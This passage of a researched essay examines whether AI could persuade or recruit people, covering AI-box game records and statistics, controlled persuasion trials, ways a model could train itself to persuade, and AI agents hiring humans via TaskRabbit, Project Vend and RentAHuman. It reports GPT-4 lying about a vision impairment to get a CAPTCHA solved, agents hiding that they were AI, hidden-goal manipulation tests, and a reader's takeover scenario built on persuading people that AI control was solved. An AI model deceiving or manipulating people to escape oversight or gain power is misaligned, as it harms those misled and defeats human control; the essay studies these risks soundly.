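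The most detailed later accounts come from a player known as Tuxedage on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* (2013), he reported one win in each role. As gatekeeper, he beat Fjoelsvider, who gave up after an hour and twenty minutes. When he played the AI, he was let out by SoundLogic, who had won all his earlier games as gatekeeper. Some months before, Tuxedage had lost his first game as the AI to an opponent who held out for six hours.

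*AI Box Experiment Update #3* reports that he then accepted two more challenges as the AI and lost both. One gatekeeper, Alexei, had negotiated a rule change that let him, rather than the AI player, decide what was true in the story. The other, who stayed anonymous, won after five hours and about 17,000 words. Tuxedage gave his overall record as three wins and three losses, but at least one of those wins was as gatekeeper. He escaped in one of the four games he described playing as the AI.

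*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* (Datawitch, 2024) describes a more recent game. Datawitch had at first dismissed the challenge as a waste of time, believing it was impossible to lose. Datawitch and the AI player, a housemate named Ra, played from separate rooms for about four hours, with no money at stake and no public announcement beforehand. Datawitch finally typed the words that let the AI out.

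| AI player | Gatekeeper | Money at stake | Did the AI get out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, March 2002 | Nathan Russell | $10 to the gatekeeper if he held out | Yes |
| Yudkowsky, July 2002 | David McFadzean | $20 to the gatekeeper if he held out | Yes |
| Yudkowsky, three games by 2008 | Three others | Thousands of dollars, paid by the gatekeeper if he gave in | Once in three |
| Tuxedage, 2013 | Leotal | Not reported | No |
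| Fjoelsvider, 2013 | Tuxedage | Not reported | No, the AI player conceded |
| Tuxedage, 2013 | SoundLogic | $20 to play, $40 more for getting out | Yes |
| Tuxedage, 2013 | Alexei | $300 to play, $750 for getting out | No |
| Tuxedage, 2013 | Anonymous | $300 to play, $750 for getting out | No |
| Ra, 2024 | Datawitch | None | Yes |

### What the numbers are worth

Yudkowsky got out in three of five games. The Wilson method, a standard way to estimate a range for a proportion from a small sample, gives a 95 per cent interval of about 23 to 88 per cent for his true success rate. Tuxedage's one escape in four games gives about 5 to 70 per cent. The ranges overlap too much to tell which player was better at getting out.

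Yudkowsky won both of his low-stakes games but only one of his three high-stakes games. This is weak evidence that gatekeepers hold out better once real money is involved. If money made no difference and his three wins fell at random among the five games, he would still have won both low-stakes games 30 per cent of the time, because three of the ten ways to choose three games from five include both.

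Players on both sides forecast their results poorly. SoundLogic gave Tuxedage a 1 per cent chance of getting out, raised it to 10 per cent after hearing about his earlier games, and lost. Tuxedage put his own chances in the next two games at 90 and 85 per cent, and lost both. If those forecasts had been right, the chance of losing both would have been only 1.5 per cent, though he made the 90 per cent forecast before Alexei changed the rules.

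All three of these gatekeepers thought afterwards that Tuxedage would beat an average person 80 to 90 per cent of the time. If he had an 80 per cent chance against the people he actually played, the probability of his winning at most one of four games would be only about 3 per cent. People who sign up to be gatekeepers are not average, so the estimates could still be right. But nearly losing seems to have impressed these players more than his results justified.

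These calculations don't account for how the games were arranged and reported. Yudkowsky's early opponents had said publicly that they couldn't lose, and Tuxedage chose his last two opponents by taking the highest bids. A reader of Tuxedage's posts suggested that people on LessWrong might give in more often than others because they take arguments so seriously. If so, the results would overstate how easily most people give in. But people who work at AI companies may well be more like LessWrong readers than like the general public.

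Selective reporting is probably worse. A gatekeeper who wins after two dull hours has little to write about. Under Datawitch's post, two people mentioned having won as gatekeepers, one of them "with ease". Suppose that AI players get out in 10 per cent of games, and that players report every escape but only one in ten gatekeeper victories. A hundred games would then produce ten reported escapes and nine reported failures, for an apparent success rate of 53 per cent. Tuxedage, who had reason to make the feat look possible, wrote that gatekeepers should win by default and that exceptions were a "statistical anomaly".

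Stories can also distort the count in the other direction. One of his readers recalled a separate series of games by one person in which nearly every gatekeeper gave in, but he said he was relying on his "extremely fallible memory".

Still, the original dispute was about whether people can be sure they wouldn't give in, not how often they do. Russell and McFadzean had said they couldn't imagine giving in, and they gave in to a person of ordinary human ability within an evening. If their reports are honest, a few cases are enough to show that such certainty is a bad guide. Alexei won and drew the same lesson, writing that failing to think of a persuasive argument was "a terrible method of estimating how likely I am to be persuaded".

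### The secret transcripts

It is hard to judge whether the reports mean what they appear to mean, because the players agreed never to reveal anything except the outcome. When a subscriber asked to see the first two conversations, Yudkowsky refused. He didn't want readers to say they wouldn't have fallen for that, and he thought they would find it harder to convince themselves that it couldn't happen to them if they didn't know what had happened to the gatekeeper. He also joked that he didn't want anyone else to know "the human root password". He wrote in the rules that the secrecy was also meant to keep both players from worrying about embarrassment over trickery or stubbornness.

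The first reason has some merit. An approach that an AI player has tailored to one person may well look weak to everyone else, and someone reading at leisure is not three hours into an exhausting conversation. But secrecy also prevents readers from telling whether a gatekeeper gave in because he was bored, friendly or entertained by the story, or because he faced something that would work on a trained security officer.

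The gatekeeper may also have had his own reasons to lose. Most players cared about AI risk, and someone who wanted the public to take it seriously might have thought that an escape would attract more attention. Yudkowsky said that he had bribed nobody and had used no "super-clever special trick". If we believe him, that rules out cheating, but the gatekeeper could still have wanted to lose.

Hal Finney, a cryptographer on the Extropians list, suggested a remedy that would have kept the transcripts secret. Before the game, other people would question the gatekeeper in public and give him reasons to keep the AI in, so that everyone could see how committed he was. Yudkowsky called this a very interesting point, promised to suggest it next time, and added it to his page of rules.

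As another partial remedy, Tuxedage let his earlier opponent Leotal read the record of the SoundLogic game, and Leotal confirmed that nobody had broken the rules. Alexei later read the record of the anonymous game and confirmed the same. This makes outright invention much less likely, but both readers belonged to the same small community, and neither vouched for the gatekeeper's motives. One of Datawitch's readers proposed asking a trusted outsider to report on those motives, for example on whether the gatekeeper gave in to draw attention to AI safety. This would answer the most serious objection, and the players would give up very little privacy.

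Datawitch came to defend the secrecy for a different reason, after saying things in the game that were too personal to publish. Another commenter agreed, and added that a gatekeeper who expected publication would have a huge incentive to hold out, to avoid being known as the one who let the AI out. The commenter was arguing for privacy, but the point also suggests that private games make it too easy for the AI to win. A company that really kept a dangerous AI in a box would presumably record every word, and its staff would know their employer was going to read it.

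### A keeper with a real job

Every gatekeeper also knew that nothing would happen if he gave in. The danger and any good the AI offered to do were both fictional, so it is hard to say whether real stakes would make release more or less likely. The time frame was also unrealistic. Datawitch noted that an actual gatekeeper would have to hold out day after day as a full-time job, against something far more capable than a housemate.

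Time limits might be a better defence than willpower. Datawitch held out for the required two hours and gave in only after continuing to play. A laboratory with a strict one-hour limit on each conversation would have avoided that loss, but the limit wouldn't protect against an AI that could resume the next day with the same keeper.

Asked afterwards whether he still stood by his decision, SoundLogic thought about it and said he didn't. He described it as something like a phase that lasted quite a while and then passed. A keeper who opens the box during such a phase may not be able to close it again. A waiting period between the decision and the release would help, but the rules of the game let the AI player skip it.

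Having more than one gatekeeper would probably help as well. Yudkowsky listed several versions with a committee of gatekeepers for other people to try, and Anders Sandberg had suggested something similar in 2002. Suppose release requires three gatekeepers to agree, and each has a 20 per cent chance of giving in. If they decide independently, the chance of release is 0.8 per cent, but if whatever works on one of them works on all, it remains 20 per cent. In Milgram's experiments, few participants carried on once others had refused, which gives some reason to expect a benefit.

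Companies now routinely connect their AIs to the internet, so today's closest equivalent to a gatekeeper may be an employee who reads a new model's answers and helps decide whether to release it. One of Datawitch's readers made this comparison and thought such employees overrated their ability to resist persuasion. Their position differs from a gatekeeper's in most of the ways described above, because they have colleagues, test results that the AI doesn't write, and usually more than an evening to decide. They also have a commercial reason to approve the release, which no gatekeeper in these games had.

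Prisons provide some evidence about keepers with real duties. Inmates have strong reasons to talk their guards into letting them go, but they almost never succeed. In April 2022, however, Vicky White, a senior officer at a county jail in Alabama, drove the inmate Casey White out of the jail, saying she was taking him to the courthouse. They were not related, and had been in contact for about two years. The jail's rules required two deputies to escort him, but she outranked the staff who might have objected, and nobody stopped her.

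## Controlled experiments on AI persuasion

The AI-box games had only a handful of players and no control group, so it is hard to tell how much the AI player's skill affected the results. Persuasion trials have more participants and include control groups, but researchers ask participants for much less than letting an AI out of a box. The trials provide evidence about superior skill and compliance, but only for persuasion.

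In a typical trial, each participant rates their agreement with a statement, such as one supporting a proposed policy, from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns them to talk with a persuader or to join a control group, and everyone rates the statement again. Suppose average agreement rises from 40 to 55 among people who talked with the persuader and from 40 to 42 in the control group. The persuader's effect is then 13 points, because agreement would apparently have risen by two points anyway. Random assignment matters because people who choose to argue with a chatbot may be unusually open-minded or stubborn.

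An effect of 13 points may mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a long way, but it doesn't mean that 13 people in a hundred changed sides. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people for a new rating after each of the AI's messages. Of the 84 people they sorted by pattern, 44 barely moved. The other 40 moved a good deal early on and then drifted part of the way back.

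### Chatbots against champions

Early AI systems were no more persuasive than humans on average. Later ones roughly matched or beat ordinary people recruited online, but nobody knew how they would do against experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute, Stanford and the London School of Economics, is the hardest test of AI against skilled humans. It reports four experiments in which AI systems and humans tried to persuade 6,923 people in 18,978 text conversations.

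The first three experiments used ten British policy questions. The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to argue from facts and evidence. The control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Half the conversations lasted 14 minutes or more.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
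|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | The topics a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top scorers from a persuasion tournament | About three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | About eight more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

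The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten topics themselves and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they could practise against the AI, see which of their conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. After the coaching, they made about 50 per cent more claims in each conversation, but their one-point improvement was small enough to be chance. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated a separate effect for each of 275 people, and none exceeded the AI's average. Of the participants who initially opposed a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various groups of humans.

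The AI wrote about 294 words per reply and sent them almost at once, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This looks a lot like Vinge's "weakly" superhuman mind, which thinks as people do but faster. But the AI's speed helped by getting more facts into each reply, which Vinge hadn't discussed. The rules may have exaggerated the gap, because the researchers had disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text. A campaigner with a file of prepared answers could probably have kept up better.

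In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. They increased the average gift by about 7 pence compared with the control group, and the AI increased it by 21 pence. However, the canvassers had to type rather than speak, and all the human persuaders were strangers to the people they wrote to. A friend or a family doctor might do much better than the canvassers or the AI.

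In September 2026, the researchers contacted the participants again. Among those who answered the policy questions a second time, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Neither kind of persuader had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving to the charity.

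How much this fading matters depends on what an AI needs from people. If it needs lasting support from a large part of the public, it has to keep talking to them, and nobody has tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. Fading matters less if the AI needs people to act only once. A donor who loses interest has still given the money, and the recruit in Yudkowsky's parcel scenario has to stay persuaded only for an afternoon.

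### What makes a model persuasive

An earlier set of trials compared several ways that an AI that improved itself might become more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models with 76,977 British adults across 707 political issues.

Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added only about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. At that rate, adding ten more points would take about six tenfold increases, or more than a millionfold in total. Extrapolating that far is unreliable, but the trend suggests that making a model bigger would not, by itself, quickly turn a good persuader into an irresistible one.

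Further training could do more. The researchers built a second AI, called a reward model, to predict how much each possible reply would move the listener. At every turn, the persuader drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one with the highest score. This added 2.3 points on average for openly available models. A small one that could run on a laptop rose from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as a much larger commercial model. Two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had given different later training differed by 3.5 points, although they were supposedly the same size.

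The number of checkable claims in a conversation was the best predictor of how persuasive it was. A model told to supply facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some methods that psychologists recommend, such as recasting an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than just telling the model to be as persuasive as possible.

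Packing in more claims reduced accuracy. Instructing the newer GPT-4o to use facts lowered the share of its claims that checkers rated as accurate from 78 to 62 per cent. The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent facts, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

Listeners were poor at spotting false claims. In the 2026 comparison with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between the share of false claims in a conversation and whether listeners felt the other side had lied. This is a problem for Mercier's view that people are fairly good at deciding whom to believe. But an AI that makes 37 claims in a quarter of an hour leaves little time to check any of them, and most people would take more care over a request that could get them fired.

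Many writers have worried that AI would tailor its arguments to each listener, but the evidence that tailoring makes it more persuasive is weaker than it first seemed. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people each debated another person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. Some opponents received six facts about the participant, including age, education and political party. GPT-4 with those facts had 81 per cent higher odds of moving the participant towards its side than a human without them. This means GPT-4 was the more persuasive of the two about 64 per cent of the time (1.81 ÷ 2.81) when there was a difference. Without the facts, its lead over humans was small enough to be chance.

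The original article also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the facts than without them. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that result in their September 2026 *Author Correction* because of a calculation error. The corrected probability of seeing such a gap by luck is 7 per cent, just above the usual limit of 5. In the much larger 2025 trials, the average benefit of personalisation was 0.4 points.

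These results give little support to Yudkowsky's 2001 idea of a hostile AI that could model its programmers closely enough to work out what to type to them. But six facts from a survey reveal little about a person. An AI with access to someone's messages from the past ten years would have far more information, and the trials don't show how much that would help.

Underhand methods have not clearly worked better than ordinary argument either. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They gave the model a hidden goal, such as steering people towards a riskier investment. They also told some copies to use tactics like guilt, fear and false urgency, and told others not to deceive. In the conversations about policy, such tactics appeared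 in 30 per cent of replies from the copies told to use them and 9 per cent of replies from the others. Yet the two groups usually had about the same success. Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less persuasion, while disparaging the other side was associated with more. These correlations don't show that the tactics caused the difference, since a model may appeal to guilt when it is already failing to persuade.

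### Getting people to act

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions, because someone can report a change of opinion without acting on it. The petitions covered subjects such as nuclear weapons, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. A signature counted only if the participant went to another page, entered a name and email address, and agreed to receive messages from the campaign.

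Across two trials with 14,779 participants, talking to an AI for about seven minutes raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first trial and 19.7 in the second.

The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Across fifteen combinations of model and instructions in the first trial, the two effects had almost no correlation. In the second trial, Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight strategies. Giving people facts about the issue worked well for changing opinions but raised signatures the least, by 16.2 points. Helping people plan exactly when and how they would sign raised signatures by 21.2 points, and letting the model mix all the methods raised them by 23.7. Research on model size and personalisation has almost entirely measured opinions, so we may learn little from it about which AI would be best at recruiting helpers.

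The AI changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the cause, but the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. This pattern would help an AI that needs a few helpers more than one that needs to win over the public. The first kind could ignore its opponents and look for people who already partly agree with what it wants done.

Results on other actions are more mixed. In the DeepMind trials, the comparison group read cards with one-sided arguments instead of talking to Gemini. Akbulut and colleagues found that talking to Gemini made people more willing to sign a petition but had no clear effect on whether they gave part of their bonus to a campaign group. In the investment task, it made them more likely to stake bonus money on their chosen plan, but no more likely to ask for a meeting with a financial adviser. In the health task, it had no clear effect on either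 action tested. Participants learned at the end that the groups, funds and supplements were all invented.

A trial on vaccination came closest to testing an ordinary decision with consequences outside the survey. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, recruited 1,297 parents whose children had not had the vaccine against human papillomavirus, or who weren't sure. Some parents spent at least three minutes with a chatbot that had been given their main reason for hesitating, while others spent the same time reading official leaflets. The leaflets raised parents' stated intentions to vaccinate by about half a standard deviation, and the better of two chatbots did about as well. After 45 days, the leaflets still had a modest effect, but neither chatbot had a detectable one. No group reported more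 vaccinations than the control group, though the conversations were brief and 45 days may have been too short for some parents to arrange a vaccination.

About 11 per cent of the parents assigned to a chatbot opened the survey but left before giving a final answer, compared with 3 per cent of those assigned to the leaflets. Unlike the gatekeepers in the AI-box games, most people an AI might approach have not promised to keep talking.

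In another health trial, *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025), a chatbot raised people's stated intention to take a stool test by 12.9 points.

A single AI-written message did nearly as well in the same trial, at 11.9 points, and the difference could easily be due to chance. But in politics, Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that a conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a written message. This may be because people have more to argue about in politics than in deciding whether to take a test.

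### Learning to persuade

An AI that can improve its own code might not be able to improve its persuasion at the same pace, because persuasion is measurable but not quick to test. In *Import AI 462*, Clark describes a start-up called Recursive, whose software proposes ideas for training AI, tries them out and learns from the results. The company reported that this works especially well when a goal is clear, measurable and quick to test many times. Clark asks whether it can work without those conditions.

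Some rough arithmetic shows the difficulty. Suppose an AI wants to know whether a new version of itself is one point more persuasive than the old one, and that individual changes of opinion vary with a standard deviation of 20 points. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of evidence, each version needs

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² ÷ 1² ≈ 6,300 conversations.

Testing the two versions would take about 2,900 hours of people's time, at 14 minutes each. At £12 an hour, testing one change would cost about £35,000, while a program can often check a change to its code in seconds for almost nothing.

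The cost would not stop a large company, and hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week. A system with access to that traffic could collect 12,600 conversations very quickly. It would still need a way to measure what people believed before and after, and its owner would have to allow the experiment or fail to notice it. If the aim is to change minds for six months, each round of learning also takes six months, however fast the AI is, because it has to wait to see whether the effect lasts.

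An AI could avoid some of this by practising on simulated people. A commenter on the online essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* pointed out that a good enough simulation would turn persuasion into an optimisation problem, because the AI could try many arguments in private and use whichever worked. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), a small model practised on one simulated listener, and its gains carried over to two listeners based on other models. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) also reports success with listeners not used in training, though it names realistic simulation as one of the two main obstacles.

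All of those listeners were language models, which may share weaknesses that people don't have. Moore and colleagues compared simulated listeners with real ones, using another AI to score how human each listener's responses seemed, from 0 to 100. Real people scored 80, and an ordinary language model playing a person scored about 65. The ordinary model was also too easily persuaded by a naive persuader. A more elaborate simulation, which kept an explicit record of related beliefs and updated them after each message, scored 81. The choice of listener also changed which persuader performed best, so an AI that practised on the wrong listener might only learn how to fool a simulation.

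*Ψ-Bench* (2026) reports more encouraging results for simulation. The same persuader talked to real people and to simulations based on their self-descriptions, and scored similarly on the main measure, with 7.85 for the real people and 7.50 for the simulations. But an AI judge gave both scores by reading the conversations, and a conversation can look just as persuasive to a judge when the real person has privately decided not to change anything.

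The other shortcut is to learn from old conversations. The reward model in the 2025 trials was trained on 56,283 of them, so the persuader could improve without new human feedback at each turn. The gain was about 0.6 points for commercial models and 2.3 for openly available ones. Training models to imitate some 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations gave no clear gain. Even so, the UK AI Security Institute keeps most transcripts of the comparison with experts private, partly because others could use them to train persuasion models.

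Old conversations may also become a worse guide as people get used to AI. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants learned how language models work by playing the part of one in training. Afterwards, their odds of giving in to a persuasive AI were 42 per cent lower than the control group's. The result was barely statistically significant, so the true effect may be much smaller. If it holds up, persuading people differs from programming a computer in an important way, because people can learn to resist.

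Still, an AI might get better at persuasion without practising it. The gap between the two versions of GPT-4o came from OpenAI's general training, and there is no sign that the company tried to make the newer one better at arguing about British politics. Self-improvement that made an AI quicker and better informed would probably also make it somewhat more persuasive. The trials give no reason to expect its persuasiveness to grow as fast as its programming ability.

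### How much persuasion is enough

The essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI wouldn't need to be much more persuasive than the best humans to gain power. It grew out of a debate with a friend who thought that power works like an efficient market, where rivals soon copy any new way of gaining influence and opponents resist it. The essay points out that Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon gained enormous power with human abilities. It adds that an AI could support several ambitious people at once, put more effort into those who were doing well, and wait years for a crisis.

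Backing many people makes luck less important. If each of a hundred allies had an independent 2 per cent chance of taking over a country, there would be an 87 per cent chance that at least one succeeded. But each ally's real chance would surely be much lower, and allies in the same country would compete for the same job. The chance that at least one exposes the plan also grows in the same way, as it does with Karnofsky's allies. The historical cases have the same selection problem as Hitler's speeches.

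The essay makes a better argument about people who are already attached to an AI. It cites cases of so-called AI psychosis, in which people have damaged their own lives after long and intense conversations with chatbots. These cases suggest that some people will act against their own interests under an AI's influence, which no trial has shown. But they don't show that the AI can choose what those people do, and someone who has lost touch with reality may also be unreliable in a plan that needs care and secrecy.

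Sceptics can reply that the trials measured something very different from obedience. People risk nothing by changing a survey answer. Donors in the comparison with experts gave away part of a £1 bonus they had just received, and people who signed a petition risked little more than unwanted email. Someone who lets an AI into a laboratory, or illegally moves money for it, may lose their career or go to prison. Nobody has run a randomised trial of such an act, and an ethics board probably wouldn't allow one.

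Results on opinions and donations are poor evidence of whether an AI could persuade people to commit crimes. In the petition trials, success in changing opinions did not predict success in getting signatures, and breaking the law is a much bigger step than signing a petition. A request to commit a serious crime would also give people a strong reason to stop and ask who was talking to them. An AI would probably do better to hide the crime inside ordinary work, where it would rely more on instructions or payment than on persuasion.

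But the trials can't rule out the small success rates that matter for recruiting a few people. If none of 1,000 participants agreed to something, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. Yudkowsky's parcel scenario could work at a rate of one in 100,000. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate was lower than that, researchers would need about 300,000 participants, none of whom agreed. The trials described here had little more than 110,000 participants in total.

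A different weakness of mass persuasion is that it needs people's attention. The participants were paid to talk. If only one person in a hundred would spend a quarter of an hour discussing policy with an unknown chatbot, an effect of 13 points would shrink to an average of 0.13 points per person approached. An AI that people already consult every day would reach them far more easily, though it might put some of them off if it suddenly tried to change their politics.

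Opponents can also use persuasive AI. One of the essay's readers expected power to become more evenly spread if AI made everyone better at persuasion. That seems right if every side has equally good systems that do what their users ask. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying the systems could still favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for. An AI with its own aims might covertly do the same by giving one side slightly weaker arguments. It wouldn't need to be more persuasive than its rivals if they all relied on copies of it.

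Another reader asked what an AI would do with its new influence if it still couldn't run civilisation without people. Someone answered that it would convince everyone that the problem of controlling AI had been solved, encourage them to build robots that could replace human workers, and take over once the robots were ready. In that scenario, the AI would have to keep engineers, investors and regulators persuaded for years, while other people examined the same evidence and had every reason to object. The trials tested conversations of about 15 minutes in which nobody argued the other side.

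## AI agents that hire and direct people

People in the persuasion trials gave up a few minutes of paid time and, at most, part of a £1 bonus. Others have done work for AI agents, such as solving a puzzle, restocking a fridge or handing out flyers. The evidence about this work comes from staged tests, an open marketplace and a few unplanned incidents. It mostly concerns how agents gain access and compliance by paying and instructing people.

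### The TaskRabbit test

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it let the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR, test whether the model could gather resources and copy itself. In the best-known test, GPT-4 needed an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep software out. Signing up required solving a CAPTCHA.

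The testers' log shows GPT-4 filling in a form on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. It offered $20 to anyone who would open the account and send back the login details, and listed solving a CAPTCHA as part of the job.

A worker then asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot that couldn't solve the puzzle. The testers had asked the model to reason out loud, and according to Boing Boing's *GPT 4 hires subcontractors to get around captcha* (2023), it wrote that it should not reveal it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it was a person with a vision impairment, and the worker supplied the answer.

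The testers had suggested TaskRabbit and later reminded the model that it could ask a human to solve the puzzle, though nobody told it to lie. According to *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, a critical blog post, they also paid, by giving the model the details of a debit card with $250 on it.

Later in 2023, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, went through the testers' account and objected that OpenAI's short summary, and the press coverage based on it, had made GPT-4 look much more independent than it was. Many readers saw only the short version. *Modern-day Ghost Stories*, from the same blog, quotes a book that covers the test in a few lines and calls it perhaps the "most frightening" of OpenAI's findings.

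Mitchell's criticism bears mainly on the first premise, superior skill, because the model didn't come up with the idea of hiring someone by itself. It matters less for compliance, because the worker correctly suspected a machine and asked about it, but accepted a one-sentence answer. This was only one worker, though, and the job was harmless as far as the worker could tell.

Software had also been buying this kind of help for years, on Mechanical Turk and from CAPTCHA-solving services, whose workers never ask who the customer is. Researchers had found solvers charging as little as $1 per thousand puzzles. At that price, GPT-4's $20 would have bought 20,000 answers.

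Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, suggest crediting a result like this to the whole system: the model, the software around it, the environment, and whoever gave it the authority to act. They also warn that one success doesn't show how often a system would succeed. The testers' hints matter because even occasional help can raise an agent's success rate a lot. If an errand has eight steps and an agent gets each one right 90 per cent of the time, it will finish the errand 43 per cent of the time. If a helper rescues half of the failed steps, each step works 95 per cent of the time and the agent finishes 66 per cent of its errands. An observer who didn't know about the helper would think the agent could do that alone.

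### Agents that ran shops and events

Later trials lasted for weeks and gave the agents more to do. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses, put a Claude model in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. They called the trial Project Vend, named the model Claudius and told it to make a profit. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on the office chat system. When it needed something moved, it emailed Andon Labs, whose staff came to fill the shelves. Claudius didn't know that Andon Labs staff also played the wholesalers.

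The people did what Claudius asked, but the business still lost money. Claudius ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks worth about $15, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and asked customers to send money to an account it had made up. For about a day, it insisted that it was a person and promised to wear a blue blazer and a red tie while delivering orders.

People persuaded Claudius more often than it persuaded them. Customers talked it into repeated discounts. In a later version of the trial, at The Wall Street Journal, reporters showed the agent forged documents that supposedly came from its board and got it to give away nearly everything, including a games console. It ended up more than $1,000 in debt. The reporters used the same kind of deception as the false invoices that fooled Google and Facebook. An agent that hires people will have to deal with some who try to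 cheat it.

Claudius did better in the project's second phase, with newer models, better tools and a second agent as its manager, and it mostly stopped losing money. But it still tried to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage.

In 2026, Andon Labs took a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and put an agent called Luna in charge of it, again with instructions to make a profit. Luna advertised for staff, interviewed applicants by phone and chose two people, who are formally employed by Andon Labs. Luna did not always tell applicants that it was an AI. An agent can now carry out a whole hiring process, but the contract, the lease and the bank account all depend on a company run by people, who can remove Luna at any time.

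The AI Village, a project of the non-profit Sage, gives several agents a computer each, a shared chat and a common goal. Its staff first told the agents to choose a charity and raise as much money as they could. The agents set up a fundraising page and social media accounts, members of the public sent advice and donations, and the project raised about $2,000. A later goal was to write a story and share it with 100 people in person. The agents wasted a lot of time on a mailing list that didn't exist, but 23 people came to a San Francisco park for the event in June 2025. A human volunteer hosted it because the agents couldn't.

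These results suggest that people will cooperate with an AI. Strangers came to a park because AI programs had invited them. But they knew who had invited them, and the novelty was surely part of the appeal. An AI could not count on that appeal for its hundredth event, or for an event whose purpose it had to hide.

A person set the agent's goal in each of these trials, and in another that the mathematician and broadcaster Hannah Fry ran in 2026 with an agent called Cass. The organisers were testing whether an agent could do a job, so the trials provide almost no evidence about what an agent would pursue if nobody gave it a goal.

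### RentAHuman

RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people, opened in February 2026. An agent can search for workers, post a job and release the payment without anyone using a browser. It does this through the site's programming interface or the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools. The site holds the fee until the customer approves the work.

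Two studies have tried to find out who posts the jobs. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) covers the 303 postings publicly visible on 20 February. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) analyses 779 job listings from 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman.

| | February study | May study |
|---|---|---|
| Job postings | 303 | 779 |
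| How the study sorted them | By the route each posting took to reach the site | By the label on the poster's account |
| Result | 99 through software (32.7%), 204 through the website | 676 human (87%), 72 agent or bot (9%), 31 other (4%) |
| Share with the label "human" | 300 of 303 | 676 of 779 |
| Main weakness | People can use the software route, and agents can use the website | Users or the site choose the labels, and nobody can check them |

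The two studies measured different things, so they don't show that the agents' share fell from a third to a tenth. In February, all 99 of the postings that arrived through software were labeled "human", so Mehta and Deshkumar would have found no agents if they had gone by the labels. The May listings may also include many that software posted under a human label.

Neither figure measures how many jobs came from an AI acting on its own. Mehta and Deshkumar found some signs of automation. The busiest account posted 20 jobs under three names, one of them "Claude", with a median gap of 28 seconds between jobs. Another system told workers to send their results to an address that only a program on the poster's computer could read. But a person can write a script that does all this without AI.

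A few posters also account for much of the activity. The 99 software postings came from 28 accounts. The 72 listings with an agent or bot label came from 20 names, and YeckehZaare's figures imply that one name was behind half of them. One person using a script could therefore noticeably change either study's results.

The site's founder, Alexander Liteplo, told El País in October that humans who run or use agents post most of the listings (Pérez Colomé, 2026, *Hire a human*).

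### What the jobs were

Some of the jobs were jokes or stunts. One agent asked for someone to meet "my human David" with a cold Pepsi at a club in Barcelona. Another offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, saying it needed a body. In Porto, someone earned €9 by walking in slow circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and filming it. The listing did not include a reason for the task.

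Others were less funny. Mehta and Deshkumar sorted the suspicious postings into six classes:

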